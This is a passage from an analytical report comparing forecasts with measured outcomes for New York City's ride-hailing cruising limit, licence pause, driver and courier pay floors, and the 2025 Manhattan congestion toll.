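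The agencies chose the last option without having simulated the two limits together. They estimated a 24% cut by multiplying the separate effects (0.79 × 0.96 = 0.76). This assumes that neither limit changes the effect of the other, although both work by reducing the number of idle cars. The agencies also played down the forecast of longer waits outside the core because waits there had been falling since the pause began.

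If the number and length of rides stay the same, reducing cruising from 41% to 31% cuts total hours by about 14%. The rest of the 21% cut has to come from fewer rides in the core, or from a 2020 baseline in which drivers cruise more than they did in 2018.

The forecast that waits would rise by only 11% is harder to accept. With cruising at 31%, a 20-minute ride leaves 9.0 minutes for reaching the passenger and waiting for the next request. If waits rise to 6.2 minutes, as forecast, idle time has to fall from 8.3 minutes to 2.8. In the simple model above, so few idle cars would push the average wait above nine minutes, and no number of idle cars would bring cruising down to 31% for the same rides. The simple model is probably too pessimistic, since drivers in Brooklyn were already cruising only 34% of the time. But an elasticity estimated at one level of cruising cannot be used to detect such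 a minimum, and the city's model assumed that companies would comply.

The agencies did not forecast street speeds, which were not among their six measures, but the New York City Mayor's Office promised faster buses. Ride-hailing cars made up about 30% of traffic in the core, so cutting their hours by 21% would remove about 6% of all traffic there. On the delay curve from the Stockholm example, that would shorten a 13.1-minute drive on an overloaded road to 12.4 minutes, before other drivers moved into the free space.

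### Where the 31% came from

The TLC adopted the rule in August 2019. Its *Notice of Promulgation* set the limit at 36% from February 2020 and 31% from August 2020. The limit applied from 6 or 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. A company over the limit would pay $350 for every 100 excess hours, and one far over it could lose its licence.

The agencies chose the 31% cruising limit rather than deriving it from the model. It was the mildest of the three limits they tested, 31%, 26% and 21%, which were 10, 15 and 20 percentage points below the existing rate. Rodney Stiles, a TLC official, later explained the choice in an affidavit. He said that the companies' cruising rate outside the core was 34%, and that the rate for Via, which specialised in shared rides, was 13% inside it. He said a 31% limit would give meaningful results without burdening the companies too much.

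Uber sued the city in September 2019. According to Axios' *Uber sues NYC to stop ride-hailing cap on for-hire drivers* (2019), Uber called the city's economic modelling "flawed and arbitrary" and its target for reducing cruising probably unachievable, and said no ride-hailing company had ever cut cruising by so much.

### What the court objected to

On December 23, 2019, Justice Lyle Frank of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, annulled the cruising limit in *Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn*. New York courts can overturn an agency's rule if it has no rational basis, and Frank found several problems with the analysis.

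The first was the definition of cruising. The TLC included the time drivers spent travelling to passengers who had already booked, but in its official explanation it blamed congestion on the roughly eight minutes spent waiting for a request. The agency could have defended its definition, since a car on its way to a passenger takes up as much road as any other, but it had not. If only waiting time had counted, the rule would have had no effect, because the average rate was 8.3 minutes out of 33.9, or 24%, which was already below the limit.

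Frank also objected that the TLC had not given the companies the economic modelling they had asked for, so the court could not judge whether relying on it was rational. This objection probably applies most widely. Outsiders could read the results and a description of the method, but they could not test how changing an assumption would affect the results.

Frank found "scant rationale" for the 31% figure and wrote that it should have come out of the study instead of serving as its starting point. This asks too much of a model, which can show how each limit affects traffic and waiting times but can't determine how much extra waiting is acceptable in exchange for faster traffic. The TLC still had to explain how it had weighed traffic speed against waiting times, which Stiles's affidavit hardly did.

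The city had also taken one of the model's elasticities, 0.060, from an earlier report on driver pay that cited the wrong source for it. The value had been set after consultation with Uber's chief economist, Jonathan Hall, who strongly disputed that it was reasonable. Judge Frank said this called the method into question. He added that waits deep inside the zone would probably rise by more than the forecast 13%, and that the TLC had not answered concerns from business and community groups.

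Frank rejected the companies' other arguments, including the claim that state law barred the city from acting, and left the licence pause in place. The city appealed, then withdrew the appeal by agreement in early 2021. The forecast 21% cut in hours therefore cannot be compared with an actual outcome.

### What happened under the pause

The licence pause had been in force for about 18 months when the pandemic began. It had little effect at first because the TLC was still processing earlier applications. The TLC issued around 15,000 new licences in the first nine months, or almost 1,700 a month, compared with about 2,000 before the pause. The TLC (2019) told a hearing that a year of the pause had produced none of the harms the companies predicted, but the pause had barely restricted supply for most of that year.

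The better evidence comes from the following months, which the TLC describes in its *August 2020 FHV License Review Report and Determination*.

| Prediction | Who made it | Evidence up to February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer waits | Uber | Waits fell 11% citywide and 7% in the business district from August 2019 |
| Less service outside Manhattan | Uber and Lyft | Daily rides rose 20% in Brooklyn, 25% in Queens, 39% in the Bronx and 68% on Staten Island from August 2018 |
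| No relief of congestion | Uber | The TLC saw no sign of a decline in the business district |
| Waits outside the core 15% longer than without a pause | City's model | Waits fell, but nobody knows what they would have been without a pause |
| Ride-hailing hours in the core 4% lower than without a pause | City's model | Rides in the business district rose 17% from August 2019, but the change in hours due to the pause is unknown |

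Uber was wrong about waits and service, at least over this period, and apparently right about congestion. But the pause covered the whole city, so there was no control group. Part of the rise in rides from August to February was probably seasonal. The pay floor also complicates the comparison, because the companies responded by managing their fleets more tightly, which the agencies thought had helped shorten waits.

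The city forecast how waits in 2020 would differ from those without a pause, so the fall in waits does not refute its forecast. The large app companies had 78,090 cars working in February 2020, almost exactly the 78,530 in the simulation. But rides outside the core grew by 50% in two years in the simulation, or about 36% in 18 months. Actual growth in Brooklyn and Queens was well below that, so the cars there had fewer passengers to serve than in the simulation.

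The pandemic then cut daily rides from nearly 750,000 in February 2020 to about 144,000 in April, and by June only 30,131 of the cars were working. The city kept the pause, and by February 2021 the total number of licences had fallen to 100,800, from about 120,000 in August 2019. Because demand was so low, this period can't be used to judge how a cap affects waits in a busy market.

### The 2019 surcharge on rides

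The state's surcharge provides a cleaner test. Since February 2019, passengers have paid a surcharge of $2.75 for an app ride, $2.50 for a taxi or $0.75 for a shared ride that touches Manhattan south of 96th Street. NYU researchers used more than 300,000 ride records and nearly a million speed measurements to compare rides and speeds inside and outside the zone, before and after the charge. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic* reports that rides fell by 11% overall (17% for Lyft, 9% for Uber and 8% for yellow taxis), while traffic speeds barely changed.

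Areas outside the zone are an imperfect control group, since drivers who lose work inside it can move there. But *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* (2022) finds nearly the same thing for a similar tax in Chicago. It estimates that downtown pick-ups and drop-offs fell by 10.6%, with no significant improvement in congestion. Passengers also switched to shared rides, which the tax favoured.

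The Chicago researchers suggest that ride-hailing makes up too little of the city's traffic to matter. That explanation fits less well in Manhattan, where taxis and for-hire vehicles together made up about half of the traffic in the city's counts. Another possible reason, based on the matching equations, is that the fee reduces rides without removing cars. If rides fall by 11% but drivers stay on the road, car time per ride rises from 33.9 to 38.1 minutes and the share spent cruising rises from 41% to 47%. The NYU researchers' results are consistent with this, but the published summary covers only rides and speeds, not the number of idle cars.

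*Transportation Interventions Reshaping NYC Commute*, a 2020 simulation of the same surcharge, also found only small changes in total citywide travel time. The paper came out more than a year after the surcharge began, so it was not an ex ante forecast.

### Academic models of caps and fees

Economists and engineers have built more detailed equilibrium models of ride-hailing, in which the company sets fares and pay to maximise its profit, and passengers and drivers respond. *Impact of Congestion Charge and Minimum Wage on TNCs* (2020) uses one to compare a charge per ride with a charge per hour on the road in San Francisco. It favours the hourly charge because that makes idle time expensive. In this model, a per-ride charge removes few cars, which fits the results in New York and Chicago. *Spatial Pricing in Ride-Sourcing Markets under a Congestion Charge* (2020) lets fares differ between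 areas and drivers move to where they earn more. It favours charging cars as they enter the congested zone over charging every ride.

New York's agencies had also considered an hourly charge. Their model implied that a charge high enough to match the effect of the 31% limit might more than double the average cost of a ride in the core, and the city had no legal power to impose one. The two approaches lead to different conclusions about whether an hourly charge is practical, and no city yet has the data to show which is right.

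No one appears to have published a check of any of these academic models against a measured outcome. A researcher could fit a model to New York's records from 2018, add the $2.75 surcharge, and see whether it reproduces the 11% fall in rides and the unchanged speeds. The records also show when each driver was available, so the same exercise could test whether the cars stayed on the road after the surcharge.

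## Minimum pay for app drivers and couriers, 2018 to 2026

New York City's pay floor for app drivers, which made the city's licence pause harder to judge, came with a forecast. So did the minimum the city later set for restaurant delivery workers. Officials collected detailed records afterwards in both cases. The two rules show how far forecasters can anticipate companies changing their apps to reduce the cost of complying.

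### How the driver pay floor works

Since February 2019 the large ride-hailing companies have had to pay drivers a minimum for each trip. As Parrott (2019) explains in *An Earnings Standard for New York City’s Independent Contractor App-dispatched FHV Drivers*, the formula for an ordinary trip is

minimum pay = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) / U

U is the utilisation rate, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with a passenger in the car. Dividing by U pays drivers for the time and miles between passengers. The $0.631 a mile covers the cost of running the car. The $0.287 a minute comes to $17.22 an hour, which the city treated as equivalent to a $15 minimum wage once it allowed for drivers paying their own payroll taxes and getting no paid leave.

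For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, with drivers carrying passengers 58% of the time, the minimum pay is (4.73 + 8.61) / 0.58 = $23.00. If a company gives its drivers more work and that share rises to 62%, the minimum falls to $21.52. The company saves $1.48 a trip, and the driver still makes about $26.70 an hour because shorter gaps between trips make up for the lower pay on each.

That incentive depends on using each company's own utilization rate. After some companies objected, the TLC, the city's taxi regulator, applied the industry-wide rate of 58% to all of them for the first year, and it was still using an industry-wide rate at the end of 2020. A company that raised its own rate to 62% therefore still owed $23.00 a trip, and the gain went to its drivers, who earned $28.52 an hour. The company saved money only if its efforts raised the industry average and the TLC then updated the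 rate.

### The 2018 forecast

The TLC hired two economists, James Parrott of the New School and Michael Reich of Berkeley, to advise on the design of a pay floor and forecast its effects. *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers* (Parrott and Reich, 2018) used records from all four large companies and found that 85% of drivers earned less than the proposed floor. It forecast that raising their pay to the floor and adding a $1 bonus for each shared-ride pick-up would increase total driver pay by 13.2%, or $335 million a year.

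They then simulated the effects, assuming that drivers would work 0.4% more hours for each 1% rise in pay and that passengers would take 1.2% fewer rides for each 1% rise in fares. The forecasters chose the other main inputs themselves, with utilisation rising from 58% to 62% and fares rising by 0%, 3% or 5%. In the simulation, waits grew by 12 to 15 seconds, and the companies' commission fell from 16.6% of fares to between 5.6% and 10.1%.

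Parrott and Reich's commission forecast mistakenly leaves out the saving from less idle time, which they said would cover 52% of the cost of the pay increase. Drivers received $83.40 of every $100 in fares. Raising that by 13.2% gives $94.41, which leaves the company a commission of 5.6% if fares stay the same and 8.3% if they rise by 3%. These match the published figures, so the forecast did not count the saving. Their other scenarios confirm this, since a 3% fare rise gives a commission of 8.3% whether utilisation rises by zero, four or six points. With the saving included, the commission would have fallen only to about 11% without any fare rise.

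### What happened to pay, fares and waits

Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020), in *New York City’s Gig Driver Pay Standard*, compared June 2018 with June 2019.

| | 2018 forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pay per trip | +13.2% | +8.9% |
| Total gain for drivers | $335 million a year | $340 million in 2019 |
| Fares | 0 to +5% | +5.9% |
| Passengers' waits | 12–15 seconds longer | 62 seconds shorter |
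| Company commission | 16.6% to 5.6–10.1% | 15% to 12.5% |
| Utilisation | +7% | About +2% |
| Shared rides | Growing share of trips | Shrinking share of trips |

The match on total pay is mostly luck. The forecast was based on a market the size of 2017's, when the apps provided nearly 160 million trips, but they provided 255.8 million in 2019. A 13.2% rise on the 2019 trips would have been worth about $500 million, so the forecast ratio is closer to 1.5 than to 1.

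The forecast also changed before the rule took effect. In January 2019, *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard*, by Parrott, Reich and colleagues, updated it with new data and a higher allowance for expenses. The new forecast was that 96% of drivers would gain nearly $10,000 a year each. Parrott forecast a 20.7% rise in total weekly pay, about 2.5 times the 8.2% rise in the average driver's weekly pay that followed.

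Much of this error came from the estimate of pay before the rule. The revised forecast put drivers' average gross pay at $22.35 an hour before the rule, but the evaluation found $28.27 for June 2018, more than the $27.86 that the forecasters expected after the rule. Pay may have risen in the meantime, and the two calculations may treat drivers who use several apps differently. Either way, pay had less far to rise to meet the minimum than the forecasters thought. The forecast put the share of trips that paid less than the minimum at 72%, while the evaluation put it at about half.

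The measured effect is uncertain too. The evaluation is a before-and-after comparison, and it presents its results as the combined effect of the pay floor, the licence pause, the $2.75 surcharge and the companies' own decisions. Fares rose by a similar amount in Chicago, which had no pay floor, so the rule may have contributed little to the increase in New York. Shared rides also declined in Chicago. According to Parrott, the TLC estimated that drivers had gained more than $150 million in the first three months alone, a pace of about $600 million a year and almost twice the evaluation's figure.

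Two of the three evaluators had made the forecast, and Equitable Growth's *New evidence on the success of gig-worker pay standards for ride-hail drivers* notes that they were also involved in the design. The evaluators were open about the limits of their method but judged their fare forecast generously. They wrote that the 5.9% rise was consistent with their prediction of about 5%, which had been the highest of their three main scenarios. In 2018 The New School's *New report supports minimum pay for app-based drivers in New York City* had said that companies could absorb the cost "without increasing fares".

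### Locking drivers out

In spring 2019 Uber and Lyft stopped accepting new drivers in New York, and they later limited how many drivers could log in at quiet times. Koustas and colleagues attribute the freeze on new drivers to the pay floor.

Parrott and Reich had predicted the freeze, which they listed among the ways a company could raise utilisation, but not the lockouts. Their model assumed that companies choose how many drivers to admit but cannot control how long each one stays logged in, and that drivers would work more if pay rose.

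Lockouts can also raise measured utilisation and hourly pay without raising drivers' earnings. Suppose a driver is logged in for 10 hours, has passengers for 5.8 of them and earns $280. If the company locks the driver out for one of the idle hours, utilisation rises from 58% to 64% and hourly pay from $28 to $31. The driver still earns $280, and has probably spent the hour waiting in the car. Lockouts probably had little effect on the June 2019 figures, because average hours were 1% higher than a year earlier. An evaluation of later years would need to track weekly earnings and the time drivers spend trying to log in.

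### The forecast for couriers

In 2021 New York City ordered its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to study restaurant couriers and set minimum pay for them. The department's *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC* (2022) found that couriers earned $7.09 an hour before tips and another $7.09 in tips. The department proposed a minimum of $23.82 an hour by 2025, excluding tips. Parrott worked on part of the study and commented on drafts.

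The department's model starts with the labour cost of one delivery, which is hourly pay divided by deliveries per hour. That cost was $4.35 when couriers earned $7.09 an hour and made 1.63 deliveries an hour. The department assumed that companies would respond to the pay floor by raising the pace to 2.50 deliveries an hour, because the pace was already much faster on some apps than on others. The labour cost would then rise by $5.18 to $9.53.

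The model assumes that the apps pass the whole $5.18 on to customers, which raises the average cost of an order by 15.6%, and that customers order 15.6% less than they otherwise would. Without the rule, orders would grow by 17% a year, or 60% over three years. With it, they would grow by 35% (1.60 × 0.844 = 1.35). Since each courier would deliver about 50% more orders per hour, total hours would fall by 12%.

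The department has enforced the rule since December 2023. The table compares the forecast with the department's later records, mainly its *Restaurant Delivery App Data* for the last quarters of 2023 and 2024.

| | Forecast, 2022 to 2025 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, without tips | $7.09 to $23.82 | $7.43 to $19.78 |
| Tips per hour | $7.09 to $10.28 | $4.69 to $2.50 |
| Deliveries per hour | 1.63 to 2.50 | 1.42 to 2.53 |
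| Customer fees per delivery | +$5.18 | +$2.01 |
| Total hours | −12% | −43% |
| Deliveries per week | 2.5 million to 3.4 million | 2.6 million to 3.3 million (by mid-2025) |

The records understate some changes because the pay floor already applied for part of the last quarter of 2023. They also count an hour twice if a courier is logged in to two apps, so the true fall in hours was probably smaller than 43%. The forecast corrected for this double counting.

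The forecast of pace was almost exact. The forecast of orders was also close, but because two errors roughly offset each other. Growth of 17% would have brought deliveries to nearly 3 million a week in 2023, but there were only about 2.6 million just before the floor. Growth had nearly stalled, although the two sets of figures cover slightly different apps. Orders then rose faster than the model implied, probably in part because customers' costs hardly changed. The average order cost 3% more in late 2024 than a year earlier because food bills were larger. Fees rose by $2.01, but tips fell by $2.31.

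The department predicted roughly correctly that companies would pass the cost on. Pay per delivery rose by about $2.55, while fees to customers and restaurants together rose by $2.58. Restaurants paid $0.57 of the fee increase, although the department had expected no material increase for them.

### How the companies cut idle time

The department changed the rule in two ways that its model had not covered. According to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it reduced the 2025 floor to $19.96 before inflation, mainly because couriers spent 17.7% of their time logged in to more than one app. It also let companies pay either the floor for all logged-in time, averaged across their couriers, or a higher rate for trip time only. The trip rate was the floor divided by 0.60, so it worked much like the drivers' formula with U fixed at 60%.

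Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub appear to have paid couriers for all logged-in time, not only for trips as the department had assumed. In late 2024 the floor was $19.56 per logged-in hour, or $32.60 per trip hour for companies that paid only for trips. Couriers spent 888,000 hours a week on trips, which would have cost $28.9 million at the trip rate. The companies paid $21.2 million, close to the $21.0 million due for all 1,074,000 logged-in hours.

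Companies had to pay couriers for idle time while logged in, which gave them a strong reason to keep couriers off the app. Within a year, waiting time fell by 82% and time on trips rose by 3%, so trips went from 46% to 83% of logged-in time. The deduction for couriers being logged in to more than one app at once lowers their pay by at most 15%, and it may be too large if fewer couriers now do this.

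In 2022 the department wrote that Grubhub, DoorDash and Relay already restricted log-ins at certain times, that Uber might start doing so, and that casual workers would suffer most. But its model forecast only total hours, not how many people would lose access. The number of couriers on the apps fell by 35%, from 109,000 to 70,000, though anyone who worked on two apps was counted twice. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Brings Order to Industry, Data Shows* (2024) reported that new scheduling limits had made things hard for many couriers who depended on the apps.

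### How the apps cut tips

In the week the floor took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the option to tip from the checkout to a screen that appeared after the order, but only in New York. The department's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut* reports that the average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery within a week. Tips held steady on rival apps that kept their old design, which is good evidence that the drop came from the redesign and not from customers deciding that couriers no longer needed tips.

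The department had described this response too in its 2022 study. It noted that companies might change their apps to discourage tipping, and calculated that with no tips customers would pay only $1.06 more per delivery. But its main forecast held tipping habits constant, which produced a 45% rise in tips per hour. The department had therefore identified both of the companies' main responses but left the costlier one out of the headline figures. If it had published the no-tips case as a second forecast, couriers and councillors would have seen that roughly $10 an hour of the promised income depended on how the companies designed their apps.

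The city then passed a law, effective January 26, 2026, requiring apps to offer a tip of at least 10% before or during checkout. The department forecast that couriers would gain $390 million a year if the apps used the same tipping options as elsewhere. In July, the department's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026) put the gain at $104 million so far, or $184 million a year. Tips had nearly doubled, to $2.29 per delivery, but were well below the earlier $3.66. The law does not require the apps to restore their old design, and at times both companies preselected smaller tips in New York than in other cities.

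By July 2026, couriers earned $27.32 an hour including tips, up from $10.48 in December 2023, before the pay floor. These figures come from the department that wrote the rule, but it takes them from records that the companies must submit.

### Seattle's floor without a limit on idle time

In January 2024, Seattle introduced minimum pay for app deliveries that applies to each task and does not cover waiting time. It is therefore a useful test of Parrott and Reich's 2018 warning that a rise in pay per trip would attract more work from drivers and leave each with fewer trips an hour, and might not raise hourly pay at all.

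Suppose a courier completes two deliveries an hour at $10 each. If the law raises pay to $15 per delivery, the courier earns $30 an hour at first. If the higher pay then attracts new couriers until each completes only 1.33 deliveries an hour, hourly earnings return to about $20.

*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) found a similar result. It compared couriers who had worked a lot in Seattle before the law with those who had worked there less. Couriers affected by the law had more unpaid idle time and drove further between tasks. The results fit a model in which new couriers enter until expected earnings return to their earlier level.

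The city of Seattle disagrees. Its own study of about 92,000 workers found that they earned more and that orders grew, according to *Seattle Report Says Gig Pay Law Lifts Delivery Worker Earnings*. DoorDash says its Seattle couriers earned over 20% less per hour in 2024 than in 2023. *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*, from the Center for New York City Affairs, where Parrott works, suggests that companies may have designed some of their changes in Seattle to turn couriers against the law. It also argues that New York raised pay more effectively because its rule led companies to manage the number of couriers. Limiting their number is also the rule's main drawback for couriers who can no longer log in, and average hourly earnings don't include them.

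## New York's congestion charge, 2019 to 2026

Since January 5, 2025, drivers have paid a toll to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, $9 for a car at most hours of the day. Officials published a forecast two months earlier and have since measured most of what they forecast. They predicted traffic and revenue closely but were much worse at predicting where the toll would cause problems. Analysts disagree about how much faster traffic now moves.

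### How the agencies made the forecast

New York State authorised the toll in its 2019 budget, partly to pay for $15 billion of work on public transport. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, buses and two commuter railways, planned the toll with the state and city transport departments. They needed approval from the Federal Highway Administration, so they had to assess the toll's environmental effects.

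The agencies used the Best Practice Model, the standard travel model for the New York region. It works much like the Swedish models, simulating the weekday journeys of households in 28 counties. Analysts ran it with different tolls, then studied 102 intersections and the most crowded station stairs in more detail.

The agencies' final assessment, published in April 2023, covered seven versions of the toll, with peak charges for a car from $9 to $23. The agencies wanted at least $1 billion a year, so versions with more discounts generally needed a higher toll. In March 2024 the MTA chose a $15 toll instead of adopting any of the seven versions. The MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation* (2024) compares that toll with the earlier versions. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the plan that June because of the cost to drivers. In November the agencies proposed to start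 at 60% of the adopted rates, rise to 80% in 2028 and reach the full $15 in 2031. The MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation 2* (2024) contains the forecast for each step.

For the seven toll versions in the 2023 assessment, the model forecast 15.4% to 19.9% fewer vehicles entering the zone. Those forecasts are 1.4 to 1.8 times the actual reduction, but none of the seven versions took effect. Even Scenario A, which had the same $9 peak charge as the toll that did, differed from it in most other ways.

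| | Scenario A, 2023 | Toll since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Car, peak | $9 | $9 |
| Car, overnight | $5 | $2.25 |
| Small truck, peak | $18 | $14.40 |
| Large truck, peak | $28 | $21.60 |
| Credit for drivers who paid a tunnel toll | None | Up to $3 for a car |
| Taxis | Toll on every entry | $0.75 a trip |
| Uber and Lyft | Toll on every entry | $1.50 a trip |

A driver who arrives through the Lincoln Tunnel at midday now pays $6. Under Scenario A, the toll would have been $9. The forecast for the actual toll was a 13.4% cut in entries.

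### The first year

The measured figures below come mainly from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers the first nine or ten months. The revenue figure covers all of 2025 and comes from slides by the Citizens Budget Commission, a non-profit that monitors public finances, for the Transportation Research Board webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026).

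| Effect of the $9 toll | Forecast | Measured | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering | −13.4% | −11% | 1.2 |
| Miles driven, toll zone only | −6.4% | −7.1% | 0.9 |
| Miles driven, whole area in the forecast | −6.4% | −5.8% | 1.1 |
| Net revenue | $0.5 billion | $0.58 billion | 0.9 |

The model slightly overstated the cut in miles driven. It forecast a 6.4% cut over an area that included the two riverside highways, which drivers can use without paying, and the bridges and tunnels into the zone. Driving over that whole area fell by 5.8%. The forecast is usually compared with a 7.1% fall, which doesn't cover the same roads.

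The measured cut in driving is uncertain. No one records every vehicle's movements, so the MTA bought estimates from StreetLight Data, a company that infers traffic from GPS signals and connected cars. StreetLight's two models gave falls of 3.7% and 10.5% in the toll zone. The MTA averaged them on the company's advice, which gives 7.1%. Over the wider area the two estimates are 3.2% and 8.4%, so the forecast ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.0. The estimates also compare 2025 with 2024, which assumes that driving would have stayed the same without the charge.

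Revenue is easier to measure, but the forecast was rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion, so the ratio of forecast to actual revenue lies between about 0.8 and 0.95. New York's charge deterred fewer drivers than expected, but that accounts for only two or three percentage points of the extra revenue. London's charge deterred more drivers and raised less money than expected.

Private car entries fell by a larger percentage than total entries. Cars, pickups and vans made up 65.7% of weekday entries before the toll and 59.8% afterwards. If total entries fell by 11%, entries by these vehicles fell by about a fifth, while entries by taxis and app cars rose by around 9%. The rise is probably overstated, because the earlier counts missed some app cars.

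### What would have happened without the toll

To estimate how many vehicles would have entered without the toll, the MTA started from a regional planning council's count of vehicles on one autumn business day each year. The count was about 640,000 in both 2022 and 2023. Because autumn is busier than January, analysts used bridge and tunnel traffic to adjust the figure for each month, then adjusted it again for weekends. The resulting baselines ranged from 580,500 vehicles a day in January to 662,400 in June.

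Over the first ten months, the toll system recorded an average of about 561,000 vehicles a day, against a baseline of about 633,000. That is a cut of 11.4%, before rounding. Small errors in the baseline matter a lot:

| If traffic without the toll would have been | Measured cut in entries | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% below the MTA's baseline | 9.6% | 1.4 |
| Equal to the baseline | 11.4% | 1.2 |
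| 2.3% above the baseline | 13.4% | 1.0 |

In the first row, the toll would miss its official objective of 10% fewer vehicles, and in the last, the forecast would be exactly right. An error of 2% is quite possible in a baseline that combines single-day counts from two and three years earlier with seasonal and weekend adjustments. The counting method also changed, from a yearly survey to a toll system that runs continuously.

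Other evidence suggests the baseline is reasonable but can't confirm it to within 2%. On the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens, where the agencies expected the toll to have no effect, traffic was 0.2% lower in spring 2025 than a year earlier, but that count lasted only a few days. Supporters of the toll argue that driving was still recovering from the pandemic, in which case the baseline is too low and the toll reduced traffic more than the official figures show.

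The Citizens Budget Commission reports that entries fell by 8% to 14%. These figures match the smallest and largest monthly cuts in the MTA's data, for January and June, so the range seems to show how much the effect varied from month to month, not a margin of error around 11%. The uncertainty in the baseline comes on top of that. According to the Commission, the MTA published the baseline for the first year only and no longer maintains it, so anyone judging the toll's effect in 2026 has to build a new one.

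### How much faster traffic moves

The November 2024 forecast table has no figure for speed, although faster traffic is the effect most drivers would notice. Estimates of the change in speed inside the zone differ widely.

| Data | Change in speed, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Taxi and app trips entirely within the zone (Citizens Budget Commission) | +1% |
| City buses in the zone (MTA) | +2.3% |
| All vehicles, hours with the peak toll (MTA) | +4.6% |
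| Trucks in and around the zone (MTA) | +5.6% |

Taxi speeds rose from 8.45 to 8.50 miles an hour, or about 0.6%. The MTA's 4.6% gain covers only the hours when the full toll applies, and it includes the riverside highways. The MTA's weekday gains also shrank, from 8.6% in March to 2.1% in October.

None of these figures is compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the toll. The bus data allow a rough comparison, because buses elsewhere in the city sped up by only 0.6%. If buses in the zone would have sped up by the same amount without the toll, the toll raised their speed by about 1.7%. Economists using Google Maps data made a more careful comparison with other American cities and found a speed gain of about 15% in the zone early in 2025. They also found faster traffic on roads that drivers commonly use to reach the zone. Their estimate covers the period when the gains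 were largest, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement lasted.

The gains on the way into Manhattan are much clearer. During the morning rush, average speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose from 15.4 to 18.6 miles an hour, and in the Holland Tunnel from 10.8 to 16.2. Queues also shrank on Stockholm's approach roads, which saved a lot of travel time. Inside the zone, construction, pedestrians and double-parked trucks also slow traffic, and taxis and app cars account for nearly half of the miles driven. These cars are charged a small fee per trip, which gives their drivers little reason to spend less time there.

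### The public spreadsheet

Charles Komanoff, an independent analyst who campaigned for the toll, made his own forecast with a spreadsheet of about 160,000 equations that anyone can download. State officials used the spreadsheet when preparing the 2019 law. The agencies published the results of the Best Practice Model, but outsiders cannot easily rerun it with different assumptions. The same problem counted against the city's cruising limit in court.

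In *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, an essay for the magazine Vital City, Komanoff compared his forecasts with the results. He had expected the toll to raise at least $60 million a month after costs, and to speed up traffic by 4–5% in the zone and 1–2% outside it. He made these forecasts shortly after the toll began, so they are not strictly ex ante. Revenue was about $48 million a month, which gives a forecast ratio of 1.25. The official forecast was closer.

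Because the spreadsheet is open, readers can look for the error. Komanoff had assumed that 1% of car entries were repeat trips on the same day, which are free, and that 4% of vehicles would avoid paying through exemptions, hidden number plates or camera failures. He calculated that raising the first figure to 10% would reduce revenue by $3 million a month, and raising the second to 12% would reduce it by $6 million. Together, these changes would explain most of the gap. Planners in Stockholm made a similar mistake about exempt vehicles. The MTA could check both numbers against its own records, but it had not published them when Komanoff wrote.

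Komanoff's speed forecast matches the MTA's figure of a 4.6% gain, but it was badly wrong by the taxi and app trip data he used himself, which showed a rise of only 0.6%. He argues that the toll still worked, because speeds in the zone had been falling by about 5% a year since the start of 2022. If that decline would have continued without the toll, the 0.6% rise implies that the toll made traffic nearly 6% faster than it would otherwise have been. However, bus speeds in the zone had fallen by only 2.1% and 1.5% in the two previous years, so the assumed trend may be too steep.

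In his slides for the 2026 webinar, Komanoff uses his model to estimate a current speed gain of 4.3%. He also estimates that charging taxis and app cars by the minute instead of by the trip would raise the gain to 6.4% without changing the revenue.

### Predicted side effects and $125 million of spending

The 2023 assessment projected that some trucks would drive around Manhattan to avoid the toll, which could add traffic to highways in the Bronx and other areas with high levels of pollution and disease. In its worst scenario, the Cross Bronx Expressway would carry about 700 more trucks a day. The agencies promised 13 communities $100 million for school air filters, trees beside highways, asthma care, and cleaner refrigeration units for trucks at a Bronx food market. They promised another $25 million for cleaner trucks and night deliveries across the region. The MTA says the agencies will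 spend the $100 million whether or not traffic increases.

Truck traffic then fell on every highway that the agencies monitored for trucks.

| Road | Trucks a day, spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross Bronx Expressway | 23,481 | 22,463 | −4.3% |
| Major Deegan Expressway (Bronx) | 11,251 | 10,212 | −9.2% |
| Trans-Manhattan Expressway | 32,124 | 31,425 | −2.2% |
| Brooklyn–Queens Expressway | 15,750 | 14,148 | −10.2% |
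| Van Wyck Expressway (control site) | 9,799 | 9,074 | −7.4% |

The fall in trucks on the Cross Bronx doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. Trucks also fell by 7.4% on the Van Wyck (last row), which the toll was not supposed to affect, so something else was probably reducing truck traffic across the city. If trucks on the Cross Bronx would have fallen by the same percentage without the toll, the toll raised truck traffic there by about 3%. That is close to the increase of 700 in the worst scenario, although that scenario used a different toll. Most of the counts lasted only about two days, so they can't reliably detect a 3% change in either direction, but they do rule out the large increase that many Bronx residents feared.

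The agencies also checked 12 places where the 2023 model had predicted crowding or delays, and found problems at two. One of five stairs and escalators, at Union Square, became too crowded, and the MTA increased the escalator's speed from 100 to 120 feet a minute. One of four intersections, at East 36th Street and Second Avenue, needed a longer green light. The 2024 update for the $15 toll had wrongly removed that intersection from the list and kept only one, at East 125th Street, which needed no change.

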